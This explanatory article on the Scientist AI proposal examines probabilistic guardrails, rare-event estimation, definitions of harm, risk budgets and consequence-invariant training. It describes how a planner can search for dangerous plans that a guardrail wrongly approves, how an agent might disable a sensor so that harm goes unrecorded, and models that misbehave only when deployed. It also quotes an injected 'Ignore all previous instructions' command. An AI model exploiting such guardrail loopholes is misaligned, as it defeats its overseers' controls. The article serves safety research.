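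The shortlist rule can tolerate some kinds of error. Suppose the learned posterior of the true hypothesis is never more than ten times too low, and the guardrail uses the exact risk under each hypothesis. Developers can then restore the guarantee by making α ten times smaller, though the guardrail will then block more actions. No reduction in α works if the network never generates the true hypothesis, because the learned posterior of that hypothesis is then effectively zero. Bengio and colleagues list how to correct conservatively for a learned predictor's errors among their open questions.

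### Calibration is an average

A predictor is *calibrated* if events it assigns a 10% probability happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Developers can test this with ordinary forecasts, but not with forecasts of one-in-a-million catastrophes. Good calibration at 10% is weak evidence about calibration at one in a million, because different mistakes matter at such low probabilities.

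A guardrail can also lose its calibration when conditions change. Suppose it estimates a 1% risk for each action in a large group. Of these actions, 99% are routine and have a true risk of 0.1%, while the other 1% are unfamiliar and have a true risk of 90%. The average true risk is almost exactly 1%, so the guardrail is calibrated. If half of the actions are unfamiliar after deployment, the average true risk rises to about 45%, but the estimate is still 1%.

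*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the language model, could change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. The experiment measured the models' behaviour, not their forecasts of risk, but it gives developers a reason to check whether a guardrail built from a language model returns the same risk estimate when they describe the same action in different words.

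### A planner that searches for mistakes

An agent can change which actions the guardrail has to judge. Even if the guardrail wrongly passes only one dangerous plan in 10,000, a planner that tries 100,000 independent dangerous plans will find about ten that pass, and it has a 99.995% chance of finding at least one.

A planner can choose dangerous plans without intending any deception. If dangerous plans tend to achieve more of what it is optimising, a search for the best approved plan will favour the dangerous ones that the guardrail wrongly approved. This happens even if the guardrail's errors are random. Suppose every plan has a true risk of 1%, and the guardrail's errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a typical error of a factor of ten. If the limit is one in a million, about three plans in 100,000 will get an estimate below it.

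If the plans are variants of one idea, the guardrail's judgements of them will probably be correlated rather than independent. The average number that pass is still ten, but most searches will find none and a few will find a great many. A planner that learns from each rejection, however, can do much better than random search.

Limiting the number of proposals would help, since the chance that at least one of ten independent dangerous proposals passes is only about 0.1%. But the limit does little if the agent can predict which proposals the guardrail will pass and privately search for a dangerous one among them before proposing anything. Training an agent with the guardrail in place may have the same effect as this search, because training rewards whatever gets through.

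The shortlist theorem protects against such searches only if the posteriors are exact. Neural networks, including those that screen for harmful content, are known to make mistakes on inputs designed to fool them. Developers commonly respond by searching for such inputs and training on them, but *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) notes that protection against one search method generally transfers poorly to others. A guardrail that withstands its developers' attacks may therefore still fail against an agent that searches differently. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to stop an agent from learning such loopholes.

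### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Developers would be better off if they could measure the guardrail's own failure rate, even when failures are far too rare to show up in ordinary tests. Wu and Hilton, at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies the theory of AI alignment, call this *low probability estimation*. The task is to estimate how often a neural network's output has some property when its inputs come from a precisely defined distribution.

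The most common approach is *importance sampling*. Suppose a model produces a harmful output once in a million attempts, and researchers alter it so that the output appears in 10% of attempts. In 500 attempts, the altered model produces about 50 harmful outputs. Each is 100,000 times likelier under the altered model than under the original, so the researchers count it as 1/100,000 of an output. Their estimate is

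(50 / 100,000) / 500 = one in a million

The weakness is that the altered model has to cover every route to the harm. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that if the altered model rarely takes a route that matters under the original model, the weights can become enormous and the estimate can collapse. If it never takes a route, the estimate omits that route.

Wu and Hilton tested several methods for estimating how often a small language model would predict a particular next *token* (a word or part of a word) on random text. They used models with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of text. They measured the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion samples, and these lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times, and importance sampling did best.

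Wu and Hilton also tried a method that doesn't look for examples of the rare output. It splits the model's internal activity on each input into two parts, then combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, but the result is reliable only if the two parts vary independently. The method did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling. They remain interested in such methods because examples may be impossible to find. For instance, an AI system that misbehaves only when it detects real use might respond to a trigger that no search would discover.

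*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison and found a problem with the original ranking. Before scoring the methods, Wu and Hilton had adjusted the estimates using the true probabilities, which developers wouldn't know in practice. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often estimated exactly zero for the rarest outputs. The method that combines parts avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's own method was usually closer to the truth, but the method that combines parts scored better when they penalised underestimates heavily. That heavy penalty seems appropriate for a guardrail against catastrophe, where an estimate of zero is the worst possible error.

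These experiments concern single tokens, but Angell and colleagues studied complete responses from five larger language models. They used 313 harmful requests that were not specially designed to get around the models' safety training. When the models always chose the most likely next token, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests and Olmo-3-7B to 0.3%. When 10,000 responses to each request were randomly sampled, Llama gave at least one harmful response to 74.0% of the requests and Olmo to 17.9%. Another AI model judged which responses were harmful, and its mistakes could inflate these figures. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 on average would flag at least one response in 63% of sets of 10,000 harmless responses.

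Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to match the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 responses. That is useful for testing, but one in 10,000 is still a hundred times higher than a limit of one in a million. They also used the estimates to predict average and worst-case harm on new requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), an earlier attempt to predict how risk grows with the scale of deployment, notes that its forecasts depend on assumptions about how well the test requests represent later ones. An agent searching for loopholes would violate such assumptions.

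The Alignment Research Center has since tried to avoid sampling entirely. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts from a mathematical description of the inputs and calculates approximately how each layer of a network changes their distribution. It tracks averages, correlations and some more complicated statistics. Using as much computation as about 5,700 ordinary samples, the method estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. Ordinary sampling with the same computation would usually have given an estimate of zero.

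That is roughly the accuracy a strict guardrail needs, but the networks were small and untrained, with random weights. Training adds structure that the method doesn't account for, and Wu and colleagues expect that extending it to trained networks will require information about how training shaped them. The method also needs an exact description of the inputs, which nobody has for the plans of a capable agent.

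## Can harm be specified so that its probability means what people intend?

A guardrail with exact posteriors can still approve a harmful plan if it estimates the probability of the wrong event. The bounds hold for any yes-or-no event H, including one that leaves out most of what people care about. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues call the choice of H a normative decision that people have to make, and concede that a definition of harm that held up under optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

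They argue that Scientist AI can manage with an imperfect definition of harm, H, because H affects only the guardrail and the analysis of the system. Training never rewards the Predictor, which estimates probabilities, for avoiding H, so training gives it no incentive to find gaps in the definition. But a planner would have that incentive if its proposals had to pass the guardrail.

### Formulas, labels and sentences

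A formal constraint suits tasks with measurable limits. Engineers routinely write constraints that keep a drone inside a safe region, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a system for medical research could have a limit on how dangerous its molecules may be. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues allow for a rule of this kind, which gives each possible next state s′ a probability of counting as harmful. The risk of a proposed action x under a hypothesis τ is then

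r(τ) = Σ P(s′ | τ, x) × P(harm | s′)

where the sum covers every possible next state.

Such a rule is much harder to write for a chatbot that should never give harmful advice, because the effect of advice depends on many facts about the person who receives it. Developers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but they would need a reliable way to find out what a neural network believes. They could also use a proxy, such as the number of complaints. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy may track harm well in ordinary conditions but stop doing so once a system optimises for it, a pattern known as *Goodhart's law*. For example, a chatbot might reduce complaints by flattering people.

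Developers who can't write a definition of harm can use labels instead. People or instruments record whether each past outcome was harmful, and the hypotheses predict these labels along with everything else. But nobody can label catastrophes that have never happened, and Bengio, Cohen and colleagues consider it impractical to label enough examples by hand. Labels may also fail to determine what people want because, according to Dalrymple and colleagues, most kinds of data about human preferences fit several reward functions equally well, even in unlimited quantities.

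In Scientist AI, H is a sentence in ordinary language, and the posterior covers both what the sentence might mean and what might happen. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues list turning such sentences into events with calculable probabilities as an open problem. They plan to train a system to propose formal interpretations and give each one a probability.

### One instruction with two readings

Suppose the managers of the water-treatment plant tell the guardrail, "Don't let contaminated water reach the public," and will accept a risk of up to 5%. The agent proposes to flush a dirty pipe into a river where people swim. The flush has a 0.1% chance of violating the instruction if "water" means only tap water, but a 60% chance if it means any water that people touch.

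A guardrail that used only the more likely reading would estimate the risk at 0.1% and allow the flush. The table shows what happens if it keeps both readings and either averages the risks or takes the highest risk on a shortlist with α = 0.01.

| Weight on the wider reading | Average risk | Highest risk on the shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.1% | 60% |
| 2% | 1.3% | 60% |
| 0.1% | 0.16% | 0.1% |
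| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

If the wider reading has a weight of 10%, both methods block the flush. At 2%, only the shortlist does. At 0.1% or less, neither method protects the swimmers if the managers meant the wider reading.

Sensor data won't correct the weights, because both readings imply the same thing about where the water goes. The guardrail needs evidence about what the managers mean, such as their other instructions or the laws that apply to the plant. Giving every conceivable reading a generous weight wouldn't work either. If "contaminated" meant containing a trace of anything except water, the plant would violate the instruction by operating normally, and the guardrail would shut it down if its shortlist included this reading.

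Bengio, Richardson and colleagues use the term *semantic coverage* for the condition that the system doesn't confidently exclude the intended reading unless the data justify it. They assume that the Predictor will meet this condition with enough data and computation. They argue that a statement about contamination has to fit measurements, paraphrases, translations and contradictory claims from many sources. An unusual meaning that fitted all of these would take longer to describe than the intended one, so it would have a lower prior probability. They recommend testing the assumption, for example by checking whether the system gives the same answer to a paraphrased or translated question.

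This argument is fairly convincing for ordinary uses of a word. It is weaker for new situations, where people may not have decided what they mean. A planner may find such situations because the readings disagree there. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to generate cases in which two candidate specifications give different verdicts. The managers could then decide about the river before the agent proposes to use it. This seems the most practical remedy, although it can only separate readings that a person or system has thought of.

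### Harm that happens and harm that gets recorded

Labelled data can support the wrong interpretation of harm over the right one. Suppose a sensor at the plant labels each day 1 if it detects contamination and 0 if it doesn't. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues compare two hypotheses that differ only in whether a label of 1 means that harm occurred or that the recording system registered harm.

As long as the sensor works, the hypotheses predict the same labels, so their relative odds never change. If the prior odds are 10 to 1 in favour of "harm occurred", they are still 10 to 1 after a million days.

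Then the sensor fails, and untreated water reaches the taps. Other evidence makes the contamination almost certain, but the label is 0. Suppose this label has a probability of 1% if labels follow real contamination, and 100% if they follow the sensor. The odds that labels mean "harm occurred" change from 10 to 1 in favour to 10 to 1 against. A second such day makes them 1,000 to 1 against. The guardrail is now mostly estimating the chance that contamination will be recorded, so it assigns a very low probability of harm to a plan that begins by disconnecting the sensor.

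The shortlist theorem doesn't prevent this, because its guarantee covers the hypothesis that generates the data. The recording system generates the labels, so after the failure the theorem limits only the probability of recorded harm. Labelling every day before the failure correctly doesn't help either, because those labels fit both hypotheses equally well.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose to prevent the first failure. Until that failure happens, both hypotheses will very probably be on the shortlist if α is low enough. If the intended hypothesis also counts tampering with the record as harm, it assigns a high risk to any action that it predicts would tamper. The guardrail uses the highest risk on the shortlist, so it blocks the action. The record therefore stays intact, and the same argument applies at the next step.

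The remedy depends on a low α, which makes the guardrail also block many harmless actions. It covers only failures the agent would cause. If the sensor breaks by itself, the guardrail has no action to block, and the data start to favour the wrong hypothesis unless someone notices the fault. If the sensor has never detected a slow poison, the record was wrong from the start, so there is no first failure to prevent.

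Tampering also needs a definition. Cutting a sensor's cable clearly counts, but it is less clear whether persuading an inspector that an alarm was false does, or moving risky work to a part of the plant without sensors. A strict definition might stop the agent from replacing a worn-out sensor.

Scientist AI stores an inspector's report as "the inspector reported that the water was clean" and treats "the water was clean" as a separate statement, whose probability it has to infer. A false report then doesn't have to change the meaning of H. The system might still answer questions about the water by predicting what an inspector would say, which is part of the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*.

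### Harmed compared with what?

Patients die in hospitals without anyone harming them, so a guardrail for medical decisions may need to separate the harm an action causes from misfortune that would have happened anyway. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) considers two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom die of the disease. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have an 80% survival rate, but doctors prefer Treatment 1.

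To explain the preference, Richens and colleagues compare each outcome with what would have happened under a *default action*, here no treatment. If action a led to outcome y, the harm is

Σ P(y\* | a, y) × max(0, U(y\*) − U(y))

where y\* is an outcome that the default action might have produced for the same patient, and U measures how good an outcome is for her. The maximum ensures that only cases where the default would have been better count as harm. If U is 1 for survival and 0 for death, the expected harm is the probability that a patient dies who would have lived without treatment. This is zero for Treatment 1. For Treatment 2 it is 10%, because half of the 20% that it kills would have recovered untreated.

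This definition is hard for a Bayesian guardrail to apply, because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. Survival rates of 50% without treatment and 80% with it are compatible with any harm from 0 to 20%. Hypotheses that fit the trial data equally well can therefore differ on H, however large the trial. Without other evidence, such as autopsies that show what killed each patient, a cautious guardrail would have to use 20% for both treatments.

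Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object to the default action. Suppose a doctor prescribes the drug that clinical guidelines recommend, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction that is far worse than her illness. If following the guidelines is the default action, the doctor did no harm by definition. Beckers and colleagues instead use a *default utility*, a level of well-being with which to compare the outcome. An action harms someone if two conditions hold:

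- The outcome is worse for her than the default utility.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The default utility depends on what people can reasonably expect. On this account, a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, but not in a country where waiters don't expect tips. Beckers and colleagues give no general recipe for choosing the default and regard this flexibility as an advantage. An ethical disagreement about the default can therefore change the probability of harm that a guardrail estimates.

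Beckers and colleagues define causing in a way that also handles harm that would have happened anyway. In one example, a military drone bombs a refugee camp that rebels were about to attack. The refugees would have died either way, so the bombing doesn't count as harm if it is simply compared with doing nothing. The definition instead holds fixed the fact that the rebels did not kill the refugees. The refugees would then have lived without the bombing, so the drone harmed them. Without some provision like this, an AI system could do any damage that someone else was about to do, and it would not count as harm.

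Beckers, Chockler and Halpern's *Quantifying Harm* (2022) measures harm as the gap between the actual utility and the lower of the default utility and the alternative outcome's utility. It also compares each treatment with the other, not only with no treatment. Treatment 1 then harms 16% of patients, because 20% die under it and Treatment 2 would have cured 80% of those.

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
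|---|---|---|
| Patients who die | 20% | 20% |
| Patients harmed, according to Richens and colleagues | 0% | 10% |
| Patients harmed, according to Beckers and colleagues | 16% | 20% |

Both definitions favour Treatment 1, but a guardrail with a 5% limit on harm would allow it under one definition and block it under the other.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues leave the definition of harm open and require only that it be a yes-or-no event. Such an event doesn't capture how severe the harm is, since "at least one person dies" is true whether one person dies or a thousand do. Developers who care about the difference would need to define several events, each with its own probability limit.

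### When doing nothing is dangerous

For Scientist AI's guardrail, the baseline is abstaining. The guardrail calculates

logit P(H | release) − logit P(H | abstain)

where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)), and withholds the answer if the difference reaches a set limit. It treats a negative difference as zero. With a limit of 0.1, releasing an answer may raise a risk of one in a million to at most about 1.1 in a million. A risk that is already 50% may rise to 52.5%, so the guardrail tolerates much larger increases when the situation is already dangerous.

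A baseline is necessary because a fixed limit on the risk of each action can cause a system to do more harm. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds, but its driver needs 10 seconds to take control. The self-driving car swerves into a fence, which injures its driver slightly. Doing nothing would have injured both drivers much more severely. If H is an injury, a guardrail with a fixed limit would block the swerve and let the cars collide, while a guardrail that compared the swerve with doing nothing would allow the swerve.

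Bob claims that he could have steered around the obstacle if the car had alerted him. Beckers and colleagues say that the car harmed him whether or not this is true, if his default is to be uninjured. They add a category of *strict harm*, which also requires that the alternative would not have turned out worse. The swerve is not a strict harm if the only alternative is to do nothing, but it is if the model includes alerting Bob and his claim is true. The verdict therefore depends on which options the modeller included.

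A test that compares an action only with inaction can also allow a bad choice. Suppose a patient has a 40% chance of dying if a medical system gives no advice, 39% if it recommends one drug and 10% if it recommends another. Both recommendations pass because each is safer than giving no advice. Giving no advice also passes because it adds no risk relative to itself, even though it is the most dangerous option.

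Bengio, Richardson and colleagues say their framework assumes that withholding an answer is the conservative option, and that cases where abstaining is risky need separate analysis. An agent would instead need a conservative default action, but its earlier actions can make that default worse. For example, if an agent opened a valve that then needed constant adjustment, doing nothing would cause a flood, and almost any further action would compare well with that.

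### Risk budgets for a whole deployment

Approving each action separately doesn't limit the total risk, even if every estimate is exact. In the exploding bandit, a risk of 0.1 per step compounded to about 0.93 over 25 steps.

A limit on how much each answer can raise the risk of harm has the same weakness. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues describe a mental-health chatbot that could cause severe harm through many small influences that each look acceptable. Suppose each answer raises the log-odds of such harm by 0.001, far below a limit of 0.1. If the effects add up, 10,000 answers raise the log-odds by 10, which turns a risk of one in a million into about 2%.

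Their second limit, which covers the whole deployment, is meant to catch this. It compares the log-odds of H when the guarded system runs with the log-odds if the system abstained from every query. This also removes the valve loophole, because the baseline is a world where the agent never opened the valve. But meeting the limit on single answers doesn't guarantee meeting the one on the deployment. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues say that developers have to check or assume that even a perfect Predictor would satisfy the second limit, and they leave open how to connect the two limits.

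One way to connect them is a *risk budget*. Suppose the managers accept a total risk of 10%. Before each action, the guardrail adds the action's estimated risk to the total for the actions it has already approved, and blocks the action if the new total would exceed 10%. If no estimate is too low, the total probability of harm is at most 10%, whether or not the risks are independent. A running total is more flexible than a limit of 0.4% on each of 25 actions, because the agent can take a 2% risk on one important action and an average risk of 0.33% on each of the other 24.

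Budgets work well with the shortlist theorem because its bound holds for every action and time at once. If the theorem's confidence is 95%, the chance that any estimate is too low is at most 5%. If none is too low, the budget limits the risk to 10%, so the total risk is at most 15%. Keeping the total risk to one in a million, however, would require confidence above 99.9999%, and therefore an extremely small α.

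The budget also has to cover the whole period and every copy of the system. A budget of 0.1% that resets each day allows a risk of about 31% over a year. A thousand copies with separate budgets of 0.1% could have a combined risk of 63% if their risks are independent. The estimates must include delayed effects too, such as a leak that starts months after the repair that caused it.

Once an agent has used up its risk budget, the guardrail blocks every action with any estimated risk. An agent halfway through repairing a pump may then have to leave it in pieces, which could be more dangerous than finishing the job. Developers would have to reserve part of the budget for reaching a safe state, and the guardrail would have to refuse new tasks before the agent started to use that reserve.

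## Can a predictor be trained without acquiring goals of its own?

A guardrail's risk estimates are unreliable if the network producing them has goals of its own, because it might understate the danger of anything that serves those goals. Ordinary language models can acquire goals by learning to imitate text by people who were trying to achieve something, and through further training that rewards answers people like. Bengio told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that honesty requires only changing the training objective and how the data is processed.

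The 2025 proposal for Scientist AI describes a dangerous agent as combining intelligence, *affordances* (the actions open to it) and *goal-directedness*. LawZero wants to keep the intelligence and limit the other two. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, calls a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A classifier trained to give accurate probabilities has no such preference, but it would acquire one if its developers arbitrarily gave one class double weight.

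### One sentence on its way through the system

Suppose that a water company's press office posted "The tap water is safe" on 3 May. A language model would learn from the post to write similar sentences. Scientist AI instead starts by turning it into a record of who said what:

*On 3 May, the company's press office stated: "The tap water is safe."*

Bengio and colleagues describe a step called *contextualisation*, which marks every record as either a *communication act*, meaning that someone said something, or a factual observation. Only direct measurements, the outputs of programs that someone has run, and proven statements count as factual observations. A record that someone said the water was safe is a communication act, and it is true even if the water was poisonous.

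The system treats whether the water was safe as a *latent variable*, a hidden quantity it has to infer. A second network, the *Explainer*, proposes hidden statements that might account for the record. These must include the claim itself, "The tap water was safe on 3 May", and may include others, such as "The company would lose its licence if it admitted contamination". The Predictor then assigns each statement a probability.

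To see how this differs from imitation, suppose the water is safe on 90% of days. The press office says it is safe on 95% of safe days and 60% of unsafe ones. A laboratory test, which enters the data as a measurement, finds bacteria on 2% of safe days and 70% of unsafe ones.

| Evidence so far | Odds that the water was safe | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| The press office says it is safe | 14.25 to 1 | 93% |
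| The test finds bacteria | 0.41 to 1 | 29% |

A user can now ask separately whether the tap water was safe and whether the press office would say it was. The first gets a probability of 29% and the second about 70%, because the office usually says the water is safe whether or not it is. A system that only imitates people can answer the second question but gives the user no separate way to ask the first.

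Training can improve the 29% even if nobody records whether the water was safe. The Predictor is trained to give a high probability to the records in its dataset, and it calculates the probability of the press office's post by averaging over safe and unsafe water. The probability it gives to safe water therefore affects its score. One post reveals little, but the same hidden fact also has to fit the laboratory test, hospital admissions and customers' complaints. Bengio and colleagues expect training to favor hidden facts over explanations that refer only to what people say, because one fact can explain many records.

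The Predictor can answer a query directly, or it can average its answers over several sets of hidden statements from the Explainer. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that the Explainer doesn't need to be as neutral as the Predictor, because the Predictor judges whatever the Explainer proposes. This separation protects against false statements better than against missing ones, because the Predictor can't judge a statement about a leaking pipe if the Explainer never proposes one.

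The scaffold, which is explicit code, decides whether to release the Predictor's answer. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%. It also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this number would lead to harm, so the scaffold returns a symbol that means "no prediction".

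### Who decides what is a fact

Contextualisation deals well with repeated claims. If the internet filled with posts claiming that the Earth is flat, a language model trained on them would tend to repeat the claim. Fornasiere and colleagues expect Scientist AI to learn more about the people who write such posts, without necessarily changing the probability it assigns to the claim. The same step should weaken attacks that hide commands in text, because "Ignore all previous instructions" becomes a record that somebody wrote those words.

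The boundary between facts and claims is less clear than the press office example suggests. LawZero lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement, while Bengio and colleagues say that published scientific theories should be treated as communication acts. Someone has to write the rule that sorts statements into the two categories, and the 2026 paper sets requirements for the sorting but doesn't provide an algorithm.

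Filing a false statement as a fact does much more harm than filing a true statement as a mere claim, because the Predictor can still infer that the claim is true. The mathematical model assumes that every observed statement is true, so it gives a false statement filed as a fact a probability of 100%, which no later evidence can lower. A broken instrument could cause this error. Recording "the instrument showed 0.1" instead of "the level was 0.1" would avoid it, but would leave fewer direct facts to learn from. Bengio and colleagues expect such errors to be rare, and recommend checking data quality and abstaining more often where safety is at stake.

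### Training that ignores consequences

A predictor can acquire goals even without pressure to imitate, because it can also learn to make its predictions come true. LawZero imagines a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and wants to forecast the result. He can make his forecast correct by predicting a defeat and then playing badly.

*Consequence-invariant training* is meant to remove this incentive. Training may not reward, penalise or select a Predictor based on the effects its released answers have or would have. This rules out both reinforcement learning on real-world results and keeping whichever saved version of the network made the fewest errors after release. Developers may still train the Predictor to forecast the effects of its answers, as long as they score those forecasts against the fixed dataset and the prior. If they later observe an answer's outcome, they can add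 it as an ordinary record to the data for a new training run.

A company would also have to follow the rule outside its training code. If it deployed ten Predictors and kept the one whose customers were most likely to renew their contracts, it would be selecting for consequences, even if customers never appeared in the training code.

Bengio and colleagues also define the requirement formally, using symmetry. They consider swaps between possible futures that are equally likely under the prior, leaving the past unchanged. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats any Predictor and its swapped counterpart alike.

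In their example, a number starts at 0 and moves up or down by one at each step. A released forecast from 25% to 75% is self-fulfilling, so if the Predictor gives a 70% chance of "up", the number goes up 70% of the time. Swapping up and down gives a mirror image of the system. A Predictor that respects this symmetry must forecast 50% at 0, and if it favours "up" at −3, it must favour "down" equally at +3. It can't steer the number to +5, because from 0 it would have to favour "up". It could still steer the number to 0, because swapping up and down leaves 0 unchanged.

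But Bengio and colleagues require this symmetry only of the training process, since any half-trained Predictor will make lopsided errors. This protection is much weaker. If the training and the initial random weights treat up and down alike, a Predictor that steers to +5 is exactly as likely to emerge as one that steers to −5, but neither has to be rare. With a thousand equally likely and mutually exclusive targets, each would have a probability of at most 0.1%, but if most of them are harmful, their combined probability could still be high.

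Bengio and colleagues concede that the formal requirement is hard to check from a system's behaviour, and they haven't worked out exactly how it relates to the plain ban on rewarding consequences. In their introduction on LawZero's website, they write that the Predictor "has no stake" in the outcomes of its predictions. The full paper's wording, "is given no stake", is more accurate because the rules limit what developers reward but can't determine what the network learns.

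### The theorem

If training produced the exact posterior, no further argument about goals would be needed. The prior and the data determine the posterior, and its guardrail would be safe as long as it kept the deployment's total risk within the chosen limit. But real Predictors will always be imperfect, and some imperfect Predictors may be dangerous. The main theorem in the 2026 paper bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous one.

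A Predictor is *dangerous* if deploying it behind its own guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harm event H by more than a threshold, A_safe, compared with answering nothing. We calculate these probabilities from the exact posterior. The definition depends only on behaviour, so a Predictor with a blind spot is as dangerous as one with a hidden goal if both let the same harm through.

The training loss measures how far a Predictor is from the posterior, and is zero only if they agree on every query. Bengio and colleagues divide the range of losses into *loss bands* of equal width, so that the Predictors in one band are about equally inaccurate overall. The bound has two factors:

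- **R_shell** is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any loss band at the start, when the network's weights are random.
- **C_bad** is the most by which training multiplies the dangerous fraction of any band, at any step.

The theorem is that, at every training step,

P(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

For the proof, let s(B) be the probability that the Predictor is in band B at some step. Let d(B) be the dangerous fraction of that band at the same step, and d₀(B) the fraction at the start. Then

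P(dangerous) = Σ s(B) × d(B) ≤ Σ s(B) × C_bad × d₀(B) ≤ C_bad × R_shell × Σ s(B)

The first inequality uses the definition of C_bad and the next uses the definition of R_shell. The probabilities s(B) add up to 1, which gives the result.

Here is an invented case with three bands, where the dangerous fractions are per 10 million Predictors.

| Loss band | Dangerous at the start | Dangerous after training | Increase | Chance that training ends here |
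|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 2 | 2 times | 5% |
| Middle | 4 | 12 | 3 times | 15% |
| Low | 2 | 10 | 5 times | 80% |

R_shell is 4 in 10 million and C_bad is 5, so the bound is 20 in 10 million. The actual probability is about 10 in 10 million. The bound is higher because it combines the worst fraction in one band with the worst increase in another.

### How much the theorem assumes

The proof is simple algebra, and the result depends almost entirely on the assumption about C_bad. If R_shell is 10⁻²⁰, the bound is 1% when C_bad is 10¹⁸ and 100% when C_bad is 10²⁰, a limit that any probability satisfies. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly compute either factor in practice.

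Training is meant to increase the frequency of extremely rare networks. For example, it reliably finds networks that can translate French, which random weights almost never produce. The theorem allows for this by comparing only Predictors with similar losses, so a general improvement in accuracy doesn't count towards C_bad. But random weights almost never produce an accurate Predictor, so in the low-loss bands, where training is supposed to end, R_shell describes networks that are far too rare for anyone to sample.

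Bengio and colleagues give a reason to expect a small C_bad. No part of the training signal depends on the consequences of deployment, so the optimiser can't directly select for dangerous Predictors. It responds only to quantities such as gradients and errors on the data, and would favour dangerous Predictors only if those quantities happened to correlate with danger. In an appendix, they treat this correlation as a separate term, which they expect to depend on the complexity of the harm and not on the vast number of possible queries.

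They expect R_shell to be small for a geometric reason. A Predictor's errors can be represented as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each query. To cause H, a large part of the error must lie in the few dimensions that matter for the harm. This is unlikely if every Predictor in the band has an arrow of the same length and all directions are equally likely. With 10,000 dimensions, 100 of them relevant, the relevant share of the squared length would average 1%, and their formula puts the chance of a share above 5% at less than 10⁻⁸⁹.

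However, the arrows may not be spread evenly across all directions. If the loss penalised errors in the 100 relevant dimensions only about a fifth as heavily as other errors, 5% would be a typical share and roughly half the band would exceed it. Bengio and colleagues warn that their argument can fail in this way. The danger seems real, because queries about rare catastrophes contribute little to an average loss. Their argument therefore requires training to give safety-related queries substantial weight, which would help if developers could identify those queries.

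Another assumption is that the number of dimensions roughly equals the number of possible queries. But one set of weights produces all the answers. If there are more queries than weights, the network can't vary every answer independently, so the true number of dimensions may be much smaller.

### Ten thousand errors with one cause

The paper illustrates the rarity of dangerous Predictors with a mental-health chatbot whose guardrail is a Predictor. H is severe harm to many users who were healthy at first. Suppose that this takes 100 users and 100 safety-critical turns with each, and that the guardrail has to misjudge all 10,000 turns. If 1% of the Predictors in a band would make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that would make all of them is

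0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰

Bengio and colleagues add that the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume errors are independent. The second point matters more, because errors can be correlated. For example, 1% of the Predictors might never have learned to recognise slowly growing emotional dependence. If these misjudge all 10,000 turns and the others misjudge none, each error still has a probability of 1%, but the probability of all 10,000 errors is also 1%.

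A much rarer flaw would change the calculation nearly as much. If one Predictor in a billion has it, the dangerous fraction is at least 10⁻⁹. To defend a figure like 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰, someone would have to rule out every common cause more probable than that.

A neural network's errors are likely to have common causes, because it uses the same weights for every query. The argument for the Predictor's accuracy depends on this kind of sharing. Bengio and colleagues expect it to handle new questions because it learns a few causal mechanisms and concepts and uses them everywhere. If one of those concepts is wrong, the mistake will spread to the answers that rely on it, so errors in those answers are unlikely to be nearly independent.

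### What counting can show

In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) makes the same argument using the game of Go. If one move in 100 is good and a win takes about 100 good moves, a player who moves at random wins with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. He concludes that predictors able to pursue a difficult goal are an exponentially small fraction of the space of all predictors, and that training is very unlikely to produce one by chance.

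Go also shows how this reasoning can fail. A network trained only to predict expert players' moves can play well, although nobody rewarded it for winning. It learned coordinated play by learning to predict people who were trying to win. LawZero's answer would be contextualisation, which treats the expert's next move as the answer to a question about the expert, not as the network's default behaviour. Without contextualisation, the count would give little reassurance.

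Researchers have disputed similar counts for years, usually in arguments for the opposite conclusion. Some argue that many more possible goals would lead an AI system to fake good behaviour than to behave well sincerely, so a system that behaves well in training is probably faking. Critics reply that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks can't generalise. Nearly all the ways to label images that fit the training examples would mislabel new images, yet trained networks usually label them correctly, because training doesn't choose at random from everything that fits.

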